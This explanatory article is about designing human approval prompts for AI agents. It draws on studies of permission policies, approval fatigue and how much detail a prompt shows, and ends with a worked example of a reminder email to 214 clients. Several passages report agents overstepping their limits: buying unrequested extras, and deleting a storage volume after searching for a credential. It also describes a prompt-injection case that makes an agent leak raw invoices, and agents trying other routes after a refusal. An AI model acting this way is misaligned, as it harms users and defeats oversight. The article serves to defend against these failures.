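An experiment with people who don't work in software suggests that fewer prompts aren't enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the extras and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so they were clearly reading. For a second group, a model handled eight actions and asked about the other ten, including all seven extras. This group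 blocked 53.9% of the extras, so fewer prompts brought no improvement, at least in a session of about 11 minutes. Some approvals of extras may not have been mistakes, since a traveller might want a lounge pass.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of extra actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the first group. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, so a developer who already knows that an assistant shouldn't read bank records should choose "never".

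That leaves approval for actions that are hard to undo and depend on something only a person knows. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and messages to outsiders as each needing an explicit decision about oversight. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often wanted an agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%).

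A person can judge a plan before the agent has done any work, and approving one plan may replace dozens of approval prompts. But a plan can't cover everything that comes up during the work. No plan at PocketOS would have included searching for a credential and deleting a storage volume. The application can turn the approved plan into limits, such as which files and recipients it covers, and ask for approval again only when the agent tries to exceed them.

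### What the prompt has to show

When an approval prompt shows only a command, the user has to work out what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval.

Even an accurate description of a single action can hide the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and both the tool and the recipient are permitted.

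The researchers showed 80 volunteers requests of this and simpler kinds, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
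| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising the facts better may have helped further, but with 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Reading the facts takes twice as long as reading a short description, which is practical for five requests a day but not for 300. Real reviewers would also see far fewer unsafe requests and would probably be less alert.

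An incorrect summary of consequences can mislead the person approving, so Hossain and colleagues link each statement to the recorded events behind it. Those records come from the software that runs the tools, never from the agent's own account. The application also has to run exactly what the person approved, and ask again if the recipient, the file or the amount changes.

### A prompt for 214 emails

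Suppose that Dana, the accountant, asks her assistant to remind the clients who haven't sent their records. She has 214 clients, and 38 still owe her something. The assistant addresses the reminder to all 214 and attaches its working list of who owes what. A poor prompt would look like this:

> **Allow send_email?**
>
> The assistant wants to send the reminder you asked for.
>
> [Allow] [Always allow] [Deny]

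Everything in it is true, and Dana would probably click "Allow". A better prompt shows what is about to happen:

> **Send this email to 214 clients?**
>
> Your request: "Remind the clients who haven't sent their records."
>
> Recipients: 214 clients. 176 of them have already sent their records. [View list]
>
> Attachment: missing-records.xlsx, which names 38 clients. All 214 recipients will be able to open it.
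>
> Message: "Please send us your records by January 15." [View full text]
>
> You can't recall these emails once they are sent.
>
> [Don't send] [Change recipients or attachment] [Send 214 emails]

Ordinary code can count the recipients and compare them with Dana's records. If the developer hadn't thought of that comparison, Dana might still stop when she sees the number 214, because she was expecting about 40. The list lets her use knowledge that is not available to any program, such as that one client has just been widowed and should get a phone call instead. A payment prompt would show the payee, the account and the amount, and a deletion prompt would show what will be deleted and whether a backup exists.

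One prompt covers the whole batch because 38 separate prompts would bring the fatigue back. The middle button lets people distinguish between refusing one action and rejecting the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend this because an agent that receives only a "no" may try another route to the same result.

### Who approves, and what happens when nobody answers

The approver needs both the missing knowledge and the authority to decide. Dana can approve an email to her clients, but a client who writes to the assistant can't approve the release of somebody else's file. Dana's answer must also arrive through a channel that the agent can't write to. Otherwise, someone could fake her approval by planting a message there.

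A company can require two people to approve a large payment, and they should decide without seeing each other's answers. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look when one person has approved many requests in a row.

If nobody answers, an irreversible action should not go ahead. The agent can do other work while it waits, but the request should expire. By the time Dana sees Friday's prompt on Monday, some of the 38 clients may have sent their records, so the application should rebuild the list before asking again. Waiting can also cause harm, such as a missed tax deadline, so urgent requests need a named deputy.

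For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown after which the action proceeds unless the user cancels it. The ten-minute hold on Dana's routine replies works similarly, but a sent email can't be undone, and if she is at lunch, the reply goes out before she has read it. A countdown is safer for archiving a newsletter, which she can reverse.

A team can test its own approvers with a method much like the one in Anthropic's study. With the staff's agreement, it can occasionally insert a fake request that they ought to refuse, with an "approve" button that does nothing. The fakes should include wrong recipients and wrong amounts as well as obviously dangerous commands, because approvers are there to catch those mistakes. If the staff approve most of the fakes, the team needs clearer prompts, fewer prompts, or a limit in code that doesn't depend on anyone's attention.
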